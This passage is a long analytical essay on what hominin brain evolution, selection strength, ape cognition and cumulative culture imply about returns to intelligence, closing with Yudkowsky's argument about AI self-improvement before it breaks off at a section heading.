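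Rivals may also be absent because the first species to arrive shut them out. A species that can live almost anywhere and eat almost anything competes with every other species that relies on intelligence, whereas a poisonous frog in one forest doesn't stop a snake elsewhere from evolving venom. Even a small advantage can be enough to displace a rival. If two species share land and one outbreeds the other by 1% per generation, the faster-breeding species goes from half of their combined population to 99% in about 460 generations, or 11,500 years. Neanderthals disappeared around the time *Homo sapiens* spread through their range, although competition may not have been the only reason.

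Other lineages have also had little time to catch up. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, a tenth of the period over which hominin brains grew. A lineage that would reach human ability half a million years after us would still be well short of it today. The absence of rivals is therefore weak evidence about returns to intelligence. It is mainly evidence against very severe diminishing returns, under which even lineages that had undergone much less selection would be close to our level.

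### How a useful mutation spreads

Yudkowsky's second argument uses two standard results about fixation, which is the spread of a gene variant until every member of the population carries it. Suppose carriers of a new variant leave 1 + *s* offspring for every one that others leave. Then the variant has a probability of about 2*s* of reaching fixation, and if it does, fixation takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*.

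A new beneficial variant has a low probability of spreading because it begins in a single individual, who may die childless. If the number of copies each copy leaves in the next generation follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + *s*, the chance *p* that the variant escapes early loss satisfies 1 − *p* = *e*^(−(1+*s*)*p*). For small *s*, *p* is about 2*s*. A variant that survives multiplies by about 1 + *s* each generation, so in a population of size *N* it takes roughly ln(*N*)/*s* generations to become common. Replacing the last copies of the old version takes about as long again.

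The table applies these formulas to a population of 500,000 with generations of 25 years. Its first row is Yudkowsky's own example.

| Advantage *s* | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 131,000 | 3.3 million |

A variant with an advantage of 0.02% would need longer than the whole period of hominin brain growth to spread through the whole population, and only one in 2,500 such variants would ever do so. Yudkowsky infers that the variants that built the human brain, including the last ones, must each have brought a substantial benefit, because evolution would have nearly stopped if the benefits had dwindled.

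The formulas also limit how many changes can follow one another. If variant B helps only animals that already have variant A, B can't spread much until A is common, and a variant C that needs both can't spread much until B is common too. If each variant gives a 3% fitness advantage, 120,000 generations are enough for about 137 such steps in sequence. Many independent variants can spread at the same time, but complex new machinery requires many steps in sequence. Yudkowsky uses this to explain how hominins could have been under intense selection for intelligence and still have brains that look like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

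Yudkowsky's lower bound, however, is on fitness rather than ability. Suppose an early variant raised ability by 1%, which led to 1% more offspring. A later variant raised ability by only 0.1%, but by then hominins competed so much through intelligence that this also led to 1% more offspring. The two variants have the same *s* and spread equally fast, although the later one added a tenth as much ability. Yudkowsky accepts that mate choice of the kind that produced the peacock's tail can have this effect, and says we should discount the record to the extent that it did. He thinks one needs a "baroque interpretation" to infer diminishing returns from the evidence as a whole. But any close contest can have the same effect, so the interpretation isn't very strange.

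The formulas also describe a variant only after it has appeared. If useful mutations became a hundred times rarer as brains improved, each one that appeared could still have an advantage of 3%. Improvements would then be much harder to find, even though *s* had not fallen.

Finally, a trait that depends on many genes can change a great deal without any variant becoming fixed. In a simple model, 1,000 places in the genome each have a variant that slightly enlarges the brain, and each variant starts at a frequency of 50%. If they all rise to 55%, and about half of the variation in brain size is genetic, the average brain grows by about three standard deviations. Tripling the hominin brain amounts to about 11 standard deviations, which in this model requires a rise to only 67%. Real variants would not have stayed at intermediate frequencies for three million years, because chance alone fixes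 or eliminates most of them in that time, and new mutations take their place. But the advantage of each one could have been tiny, since selection was shifting all of them together.

### The selection that brain growth required

The fossil record allows a rough estimate of the minimum selection required. Brains grew by about 0.001% per generation over some 120,000 generations, as calculated earlier. Brain size within a population has a standard deviation of about 10% of the average, so the increase was about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation.

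Offspring inherit only part of their parents' advantage. In the breeder's equation, a trait's change per generation equals the selection differential (the parents' average minus the population's) multiplied by heritability, the share of variation in the trait due to inherited differences. If heritability is one half, the parents of each generation needed brains that were, on average, about 0.0002 standard deviations larger than the population's average. In people today that is less than 0.03 cm³, about the volume of a grain of rice. Selection would have been strong enough if the smallest-brained person in every 23,000 had left no children and everyone else had reproduced equally.

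Although selection was this weak, chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase in average brain size. If 10,000 people bred in each generation, a common rough figure for early humans, random drift over 120,000 generations would typically have moved the average by about 2.4 standard deviations in either direction, but it actually rose by about 11. A fossil analysis by Miller and colleagues also favoured an accelerating upward trend over random drift.

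Hominin brains could have grown much faster than they did. With a selection differential of 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what the milder of the two dog breeders applied, brain size would have tripled in about 1,200 generations. So a shortage of inherited variation in brain size did not limit how fast hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky is right that size alone was not the obstacle.

On average, a hominin whose brain was 10% larger than its neighbours' had only about 0.02% more offspring. The most natural reading is that brains were usually close to the best size for the circumstances, and that better design, better food or stiffer competition gradually raised the best size. So such weak selection doesn't show that design was the obstacle to larger brains.

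The estimate is also a net figure. If selection favoured larger brains in 51% of generations and smaller ones in 49%, with a differential of 0.01 each time, the net effect would be the same 0.0002 per generation, but the total amount of selection would be fifty times as great. Selection for better wiring would be included only if it also changed brain size. The total selection on hominin minds could therefore have been far greater than the growth of their brains required.

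### When brains pull bodies along

A trait can grow without selection acting on it directly. Animals bred for larger brains tend to get larger bodies too, because some genes affect both. In *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, Grabowski (2016) asked how much of the increase in hominin brain and body size came from such links. He measured how brain and body mass vary together in 662 people, 65 chimpanzees and several other primates, then calculated what selection on each trait would have produced the changes seen in fossils.

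The link between brain and body size was about as strong in humans as in chimpanzees, so he assumed that it was similar in extinct hominins. Between *Australopithecus afarensis* and early *Homo erectus*, brain mass grew by almost 70% and body mass by about 30%, and in his calculation selection for larger brains explained both increases. When he instead used genetic estimates from 136 pairs of twins, the calculation implied that selection for larger brains would have increased body mass by more than it actually grew, so selection must also have acted against larger bodies. In one version of the analysis, selection also favored larger bodies, but only between early *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, a later species close to the ancestry of living people.

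Grabowski describes the selection on brains as strong, but he calculated the total over a whole transition, while the tiny figures above are per generation. The next table divides his total among the generations available, using his brain masses, the midpoints of his date ranges, and a split from the chimpanzee line seven million years ago. It assumes the same heritability and spread as before.

| Step | Growth in brain mass | Million years | Selection differential per generation |
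|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee-like ancestor to *A. afarensis* | 22% | 3.7 | 0.00003 |
| *A. afarensis* to early *H. erectus* | 68% | 1.7 | 0.00016 |
| Early *H. erectus* to *H. heidelbergensis* | 66% | 1.4 | 0.00019 |
| *H. heidelbergensis* to living people | 1% | 0.4 | 0.00001 |

The two middle steps needed almost the same total selection, though the later one needed slightly more per generation. The last row is misleading on its own because living people have smaller brains than their Ice Age ancestors. If the last step is measured to Ice Age *Homo sapiens* instead, selection per generation is about 0.0003, the highest of any step.

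These numbers show that selection for larger brains was probably several times stronger after *Australopithecus afarensis* than before, so elapsed time is a bad substitute for the amount of selection. They can't show whether returns to selection diminished. They are calculated from the change in brain size by assuming that a given amount of selection always produces the same proportional change, which rules out diminishing returns in brain size from the start, and they don't measure ability.

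In comments on Grabowski's article, Bárbara Costa, Daniela Rossoni and Gabriel Marroig noted that he left out traits such as the pelvis and the long bones, and that selection on those could have changed body size. Simon Neubauer objected that an analysis of only four or five well-known species leaves out many fossils in between. If early *Homo erectus* came from the much lighter *Australopithecus africanus*, the main version of the analysis also requires some selection for larger bodies. The result for brains is more robust than the result for bodies, since the estimated selection on brains hardly changed when Grabowski removed the link between brain and body size.

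### Simulated hominins

Another approach is to model brain evolution and see which conditions produce human-sized brains. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) simulates females who divide their energy between growing their brains, reproductive tissue and the rest of their bodies. The brain uses some of its energy to learn skills, which bring in more energy. A female may face a challenge from the environment, alone or with a partner, or she may compete, either alone against another individual or with a partner against another pair.

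Human-sized brains and bodies evolved when 60% of the challenges were solitary challenges against the environment, 30% were cooperative and 10% were between groups. Cooperation alone made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's brain instead of spending energy on her own. Competition between individuals set off arms races, but these didn't lead to stable human-sized brains because such brains use so much energy.

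Every version of the model that matched a hominin species had diminishing returns to learning, meaning that each extra unit of skill brought in less additional energy than the last. Brains could still grow to human size if returns fell slowly, but they stayed at the size of earlier species if returns fell quickly. The modelers suggest that culture could slow the fall, since a skilled individual can keep learning from what others know.

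González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, traced the evolution of brain size in the same model and concluded that selection never acts directly on the brain. Selection acts on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility, and larger brains evolve because brain size becomes genetically correlated with follicle number. McElreath (2018), discussing the first version of the model in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, had written that the explanation for our brains must lie in how they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

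The conflict is partly about which effects count as selection on the brain. The model assumes that survival doesn't depend on the brain and that fertility is proportional to follicles, so selection acts directly only on follicles. A brain can still affect fitness indirectly by bringing in energy. In an earlier draft of a later paper, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that when these indirect effects are included, larger brains were usually favourable early in the simulated history and slightly unfavourable late in it. The result is still a reason for caution about Grabowski's method, which assumes that selection on unmeasured traits didn't change brain size.

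In the same draft's simulations, Neanderthals' brains are 45% larger than those of *Homo erectus*, but their skill is only 7% higher. The gain in skill is small because the model sets the energy needed to maintain memories about 39% higher for Neanderthals, not because returns to brain size diminish steeply. If that energy were the same for both species, skill would rise in proportion to brain size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that later hominins learned more complex skills rather than more of them, which would make the amount of stored skill a poor measure of ability.

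The published version, *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), compares the model with fossils. The model reproduces the final brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo* and much of the timing of human childhood. The match in final sizes is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose the mix of challenges to produce those sizes. The model's paths to those sizes are less accurate. Neanderthal brains reach full size much too early, and brains on the way to *Homo habilis* swing between about 400 and 1,000 grams.

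The model also can't show how much selection evolution required. To convert its steps into years, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles assume that each new variant takes 500 generations to fix. By the formula above, this requires an advantage of about 5% in a population of 500,000. They call this assumption an illustration because they haven't yet fitted the speed of evolution to data.

### Selection in the last 10,000 years

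Researchers can use ancient DNA to track gene variants becoming more or less common. In a 2007 study that shocked Yudkowsky, John Hawks and colleagues argued from molecular evidence that genetic change in humans may have sped up a hundredfold since farming began. Yudkowsky noted that much of this change might concern milk, wheat and skin colour rather than intelligence. If some did concern intelligence, culture might not explain all recent gains in ability.

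At the time, researchers had to infer past selection mostly from the genomes of living people, where later mixing between populations can hide its traces. This is one reason Pandey, Harris and colleagues (2024) searched 708 ancient samples spanning 7,000 years in *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe*. The largest study so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* by Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), who used DNA from 15,836 ancient and 6,438 living people to look for variants whose frequency kept rising or falling by more than migration and chance could explain.

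They found 479 places in the genome where selection was almost certain. The variants there typically carried an advantage or disadvantage of just under 1%. They estimate that there are more than 3,800 such places in all. But directional selection accounted for only about 2% of the changes in variant frequencies. Most of the strong cases involved immunity and related traits, and selection on those intensified in the Bronze Age. Strongly selected variants were no more likely than others to affect mental traits.

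Akbari and colleagues are more careful than the Broad Institute's announcement, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, which presents this as an acceleration. If selection had been this strong and steady for tens of thousands of years, populations should differ completely at many places in the genome, but they hardly do so anywhere. Selection may have become more intense since farming began, but the simplest explanation is that it keeps changing direction. For example, one variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%.

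In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) examined 7,244 people from five regions of the world and also found that the strength of selection often changed. They identified only 31 clear signals, 24 of them in Europe, largely because they set a stricter threshold and had less data from outside Europe. Both teams agree that variants have rarely swept to fixation in recent human evolution, which counts against any argument that treats adaptation as a series of completed sweeps.

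For traits shaped by thousands of variants, researchers use polygenic scores. They compare the genomes of many living people to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait, such as intelligence test results, then add up each person's variants, weighted by those estimates. Akbari and colleagues found that the average polygenic score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before 2,000 years ago. The scores for household income and years of schooling also rose, but the score for brain volume showed no detectable change.

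If the result is right, inherited influences on ability can change while brain size doesn't, as one would expect if selection was improving the brain's design. The rate of change is about 0.002 standard deviations per generation, roughly twenty times faster than the long-run growth of brains, though the first is measured in standard deviations of genetic scores and the second in standard deviations of actual brain size. That rate can't have lasted long, because over three million years it would add up to more than 200 standard deviations.

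Polygenic scores can also mislead. Suppose northern Europeans are taller than southern Europeans partly because of their diet. Any variant that is more common in the north will then seem to increase height, and a migration from the north will look like selection for height. Akbari and colleagues found an apparently overwhelming trend in the height score over time, but it disappeared once they corrected for ancestry.

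They checked whether the scores for mental traits were affected in the same way by repeating the test for schooling with effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry doesn't follow the same patterns. They again found a rise. Effects measured within families also indicated a rise, but the evidence was weak (*p* values between 0.015 and 0.03). Colbran and colleagues went further by leaving out of each test the population in which the effects had been measured. Across 33 traits, their strongest result was selection that kept women's waist-to-hip ratio from changing.

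Even a real rise in the score wouldn't show that Stone Age people were under selection for intelligence. The variants' effects were estimated in industrial societies, and nobody took tests or went to school during most of the period. Many of the variants also reduce risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. The direction of selection can also change, since it reduced the score for schooling in Iceland over the last century.

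The bigger limitation is that all of this happened after hominin brains had reached their modern size. In The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, David Reich, whose laboratory led the West Eurasian study, calls the time between one and two million years ago the most important in human evolution and says ancient DNA can't be used to study it. Nobody has measured the strength of selection when hominin brains grew most.

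## How much of the human advantage belongs to individual brains

Technological achievements such as the Moon landing exaggerate how much more able one human is than one chimpanzee, because whole societies produce them. Population size, language and inherited knowledge all contribute.

Population size alone makes a large difference. About 8 billion people are alive, compared with at most 300,000 chimpanzees. Suppose that a member of either species has a one-in-a-billion chance of inventing a certain device during its life. Humans would invent it about eight times per generation, and chimpanzees about once in 3,300 generations. Humans would also be more likely to keep the invention, because they can explain to one another how it works.

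Human societies differ enormously in technology without differing in brain size. *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) compares average energy use per person across countries, including fuel and electricity. In 2014 it ranged from 200 watts in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar, a 130-fold difference. Industrial life has hardly changed the energy used by people's own bodies. If technology can vary this much between people with the same kind of brain, it is a poor measure of the effect of a fourfold difference in brain size.

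### Children and apes on the same tests

Testing children before they have acquired much inherited knowledge can reduce its influence on the results. Herrmann, Call and colleagues did this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), comparing 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six.

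The young children should have been ahead by similar margins on every kind of task if larger brains make all thinking more efficient, but only on social tasks if humans mainly evolved special skills for learning from other people.

Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two amounts and reaching for a reward with a stick. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following an experimenter's gaze and working out what someone had tried and failed to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

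| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

By two and a half, a child's brain is more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, yet the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for living in cultural groups, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that set human adults apart from apes.

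Both halves of the result depend heavily on a few trials. The tie on causality comes from a single trial with a stick, in which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children succeeded. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. The three social learning trials produced about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks. Without them, the gap falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

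Lucky guesses also hide differences between species, and they were possible in 90% of the physical tasks, compared with a third of the social ones. In one causality task, participants had to use a noise to find a reward. The chimpanzees got 61% right and the children 85%. If guessing gives 50%, the chimpanzees were 22% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the children 70%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be better at understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts, rather than at social life in particular.

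Researchers have since given the tests to many other species. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, bonobos performed similarly to the other apes, and ravens matched the apes on an adapted version. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, baboons and macaques also did about as well as the apes. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that four parrot species matched chimpanzees on the social tasks and did worse on the physical ones. But the parrots often scored no better than chance, even though the same species had done well in earlier experiments.

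The macaques scored about the same as the chimpanzees, which makes the tie between children and chimpanzees less informative. A macaque's brain is less than a quarter the size of a chimpanzee's, and apes do better than monkeys in many other experiments. Tests that barely separate macaques from chimpanzees may also miss real differences between chimpanzees and children.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) objects to the social results. It examines nine studies that reported an advantage for children, including the one that produced these results. In all nine, the researchers tested apes in cages and children outside them, recruited the two groups differently and used different procedures. The children had also spent their lives among people who point at things, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions. In an earlier study of pointing, two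 apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children.

Small differences in procedure can greatly affect comparisons between apes and human infants. In one study, about half of the infants pointed at toys they couldn't reach, while none of the apes gestured at food without first moving closer to it. But the toys were less than two metres away, while the food was six metres away. When Leavens and others offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances close to the infants', about half of the chimpanzees signalled without moving closer.

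If upbringing produces much of the children's advantage, the scores exaggerate the difference between the two species' brains. But upbringing probably doesn't produce the whole advantage. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) cites a rule of thumb that great apes can normally reach the level of a three-and-a-half-year-old child, but no further. Something about human brains lets children keep learning long after that age.

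### What animals learn from one another

Many animals have culture in the sense that they learn behaviour from one another. In cumulative culture, knowledge and technique build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Some researchers think that apes can't develop cumulative culture because they don't copy know-how. On this view, an ape that sees another eating nuts may learn that nuts are worth attention, but it has to work out for itself how to crack them. Ape groups could then have lasting traditions only in behaviour that any member could invent.

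van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. They gave 66 chimpanzees in Zambia a box that released food if an animal fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. In three months, none of the chimpanzees worked this out. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups and let the others watch. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 of the 64 untrained chimpanzees learned to use the box. All 14 had first seen others succeed at least nine times.

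Chimpanzees can therefore learn a skill that they fail to invent, but not very reliably. One female saw 406 successful demonstrations and never managed the skill herself. The experiment covers only one step of cumulative culture, since no chimpanzee improved the technique and passed the improvement on.

Chimpanzees can also adopt a better technique. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2013), in *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, gave them tubes for drinking juice through a small hole. Some dipped the tube in and others sucked through it, which is much more efficient, and sucking spread by social learning. But in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, few chimpanzees switched to a better way of opening a puzzle box while their old method still worked. Once the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those that watched a skilled animal did switch.

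Some researchers believe that wild chimpanzees have cumulative culture. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Christophe Boesch's argument, made after more than 30 years of fieldwork, that chimpanzees in different places have added local refinements to shared ways of cracking nuts, extracting honey and fishing for termites. Boesch inferred this history from present differences, because nobody saw the refinements accumulate.

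Accumulating improvements may not always require much intelligence. In a pigeon experiment that van Leeuwen and colleagues describe, researchers repeatedly replaced experienced birds with newcomers, and the flocks' routes home became more efficient over these "generations". But there is a limit to how short a route can get, whereas human knowledge can also grow by adding new kinds of tools.

### Stone tools and brain size

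The archaeological record shows roughly when hominins began to accumulate techniques. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. The Oldowan toolkit, mainly sharp flakes struck from stone, appears about 2.9 million years ago. The Acheulean, known for handaxes shaped on both sides, appears about 1.75 million years ago.

The earliest tools don't by themselves show much intelligence. *Flake production* (Proffitt, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that wild capuchin monkeys make similar sharp flakes by accident when they crack nuts. But some Oldowan toolmakers were skilled. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes careful, controlled flaking at a Kenyan site at least 2.27 million years old.

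In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps in 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. They compared these with the tools of living primates, the work of inexperienced human toolmakers and randomly struck flakes (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). The next table lists their results alongside the average brain volumes given earlier.

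| Period (years ago) | Most steps in one sequence | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 4 | 457 (*A. afarensis*) to 609 (*H. habilis*) |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 7 | 949 (*H. erectus*) |
| After 600,000 | 18 | 1,282 (*H. heidelbergensis*) to 1,469 (*H. sapiens*) |

Brain volume doubled between *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo erectus*, while the longest toolmaking sequence grew from four steps to seven. Brain volume then grew by 55% up to Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, while the longest sequence reached 18 steps. If the number of steps measured individual ability, that ability would have risen as brain size to the power 0.8 in the first period and 2.2 in the second, so returns would have gone from sublinear to strongly superlinear. Paige and Perreault's simpler explanation is that hominins began to build on the knowledge of earlier generations about 600,000 years ago.

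The long periods of little change in tools also suggest that larger brains didn't quickly produce better ones. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence*, the handaxe was almost the only tool in the record for over a million years, and its design hardly changed. Key describes somewhat more innovation in that period, such as systematic toolmaking from bone by 1.5 million years ago and planned production of large flakes by about 900,000 years ago. Wood and hide seldom survive, so the full toolkit was probably more varied than the stone tools alone.

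Researchers also disagree about when teaching and language became important. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, judged what kind of teaching each of 103 Stone Age practices would have needed. They think hominins could explain things to one another at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and some speech, and that modern language emerged mainly between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Key notes that brain anatomy suggests language began earlier, and that even the first handaxes may have required it.

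Average brain volume peaked about 50,000 years ago, and the most dramatic changes in human behavior came later. Colagè and d'Errico cite evidence that symbolic objects became much more common after 45,000 years ago, and that the increase isn't just due to older objects having decayed. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Brain growth can't explain any of these changes, though large brains may have been necessary for them.

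But if cumulative culture began only 600,000 years ago, it can't easily explain the early growth of the brain, because brains had already doubled in size by then. Simpler social learning may have contributed. Key argues that tools and biology began influencing each other before the oldest known stone tools were made. Better tools would have improved the diet, which could have supported larger brains that were better at making and using tools.

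### Population size and lost skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to this shared stock of knowledge, and that individuals aren't especially clever without it. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861 in a region where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate a local fern called nardoo without preparing it as the local people did, and it probably made them ill. Their brains were as large as anyone's, but they lacked the knowledge that Aboriginal people had built up over generations.

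In 2004 Henrich published a model of how population size affects such knowledge. Everyone in a population of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread *β*, and some turn out better than the original. The best copy in the new generation becomes the next model. On average, the best skill changes in each generation by

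−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves only if the population is larger than *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). This threshold is about 230 people for a skill whose typical loss (*α*) is six times the spread (*β*), and about 12,400 for a harder skill whose loss is ten times the spread. If a population falls below the threshold for a skill, people gradually get worse at it, even though their brains haven't changed.

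In this model, returns to population size are logarithmic, since each doubling adds the same amount, 0.69*β*, to the improvement per generation. But the improvements accumulate, so a population above the threshold can keep getting more skilled for as long as the model holds, even if neither brains nor the population grow.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. A few thousand people lived there when Europeans arrived, and they had much simpler tools than mainlanders. Archaeologists have found that bone tools and fishing had disappeared over the preceding millennia. Henrich concluded that the population was too small to maintain the most difficult skills. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, which supports a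 link with population.

Critics question both the Tasmanian case and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment, so the change needn't have been an accidental loss. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people often learn from parents rather than from the most skilled person in the population, and that studies of hunter-gatherers generally don't find the predicted link with population size. Kline and Boyd sampled only ten societies. *Complexity and technological evolution* adds that a growing number of inventions doesn't show that individual technologies are becoming more complex.

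The oldest toolkit seems never to have disappeared. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the dates of African Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that hominins forgot how to make stone tools. This is consistent with Henrich's model, in which even a small population can maintain an easy skill. A large population isn't enough for technological progress, but the model shows how groups with equally good brains could end up with very different technologies.

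### A gain that can happen only once

If culture explains most of what humans have achieved, the jump from apes to humans may be a poor guide to what the next increase in intelligence would bring. On this argument, our ancestors' intelligence rose gradually until they could talk and learn well enough for knowledge to accumulate, which gave them access to what thousands of generations had discovered. A mind somewhat better than ours couldn't repeat that gain, because humans already have language and culture.

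A simple model shows how small differences between individuals could have such a large effect. Suppose that each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and retains a fixed share of what its parents knew. The group's knowledge levels off at 2 units if each generation retains 50%, at 10 units if it retains 90%, and at 100 units if it retains 99%. Individuals who retain 99% instead of 50% are about twice as good at learning from their parents, but their group ends up knowing fifty times as much.

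If existing knowledge also helps people make discoveries, there is a true threshold above which knowledge grows without limit. Suppose that each generation retains 90% of its parents' knowledge, discovers 1 unit unaided, and discovers 5 more for every 100 units its parents had. The total still levels off, at 20 units. If every 100 units lead to 15 new ones instead, knowledge grows by more than 5% per generation without limit.

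In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so species improve mainly through slow genetic change. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation had learned. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives, Pope calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Individual brains could then have improved smoothly while human achievements suddenly took off.

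The figure of 100,000 shouldn't be taken literally. It treats an update in one brain as comparable to a generation of natural selection across a population, although these are different processes with no known common unit. The one part in 10,000 is also an assumption. But the qualitative point is sound, since technology has changed enormously in the last 10,000 years while human brains have changed little.

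Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, attributes more of the human advantage to larger brains. Cannell estimates that a human brain does about ten times as much effective learning as a chimpanzee's, mostly because it is three times as large and takes about twice as long to mature. But Cannell thinks the main new ability was language, which gives each person a compressed version of what earlier people learned. The experience available to one human therefore grows with the number of people who have lived, while a chimpanzee has little beyond its own.

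In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's account. Many animals learn from their parents, and about 10% of neurons in some areas of monkey cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit argues that if passing on more knowledge had been so valuable, animals should have evolved to do it long before humans. Perhaps the crucial change was in what hominins passed on, such as a new way of communicating, rather than in how much they could pass on.

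In a comment on Kulveit's reply, Cannell argues that without symbolic language, none of the animal channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. The Zambian chimpanzees fit this fairly well, since most of them failed to learn one short sequence from many demonstrations. But Kulveit is right that the cause of the human change remains uncertain. Culture alone can't explain the change, because something about human brains must have made cumulative culture possible.

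Yudkowsky has two replies to the argument that the gain can happen only once. The first is that humans may be barely over the threshold. Culture changes much faster than genes, so the first species able to build a civilisation would probably do so before evolution had made it much more intelligent. If so, intelligence well above ours may be possible. The second is that more thresholds may lie ahead, and that we might be no better at recognising them than chimpanzees are at imagining science.

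The reply that humans are barely over the threshold is the stronger one. It fits the long delay between the first *Homo sapiens* and farming, although climate and small populations could also explain the delay. But it doesn't show that further improvements would be easy to make. Unknown thresholds are hard to rule out, but nobody has evidence for one that a better brain would cross. Cannell also allows for further transitions, but sees no reason to think that larger brains would automatically produce them.

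A modest improvement in learning could still have a large effect if it lasted for many generations, even though humans can't start accumulating knowledge a second time. In the model above, knowledge that grows by 5% per generation increases about 130-fold in 100 generations. If slightly better learners raise the growth rate to 10%, knowledge increases almost 14,000-fold over the same period.

### What is left for the brain to explain

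These accounts differ widely in how much of the gap in ability they leave for individual brains to explain. The table assumes, arbitrarily, that humans have achieved 1,000 times as much as chimpanzees on some suitable scale, and divides that figure between culture (including population size and language) and the individual brain. If brains grew fourfold with no change in design, individual ability would have had to scale as brain size raised to the power in the last column.

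| Gap due to culture | Gap left for individual brains | Implied power of brain size |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000-fold | 5.0 |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 3.3 |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 1.7 |
| 250-fold | 4-fold | 1.0 |
| 500-fold | 2-fold | 0.5 |

Someone who treats technology as a direct measure of individual intelligence is in the top row and must conclude that returns to brain size, brain design or both were enormous. Henrich's and Pope's accounts point towards the lower rows, where returns to brain size may be sublinear even if brain design never improved. Cannell's account does too, but gives brain growth a larger role. Yudkowsky accepts that numbers and communication matter, but thinks individual humans are far more able than chimpanzees, mostly because of better design. Any improvement in design reduces the implied power further in every row.

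A change in the brain can have a small effect on each individual and a large one on the group, so credit for the human advantage doesn't divide neatly between them. In the retention model, individuals became twice as good at learning from their parents, and the knowledge their group accumulated over many generations grew fiftyfold. If a fourfold larger brain caused this change, individual learning rose as brain size to the power 0.5, which is a sublinear return, while the group's knowledge rose as brain size to the power 2.8, which is superlinear.

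## What the record implies for artificial intelligence

Natural selection did not improve as hominins became more intelligent. Mutations stayed random, and no hominin could use a better brain to design a still better one for its children. Yudkowsky argues from this that if selection could keep producing steady gains in ability without itself improving, an AI that uses each gain to find the next should improve faster and faster. He adds that people developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains.

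### Constant effort and reinvested effort

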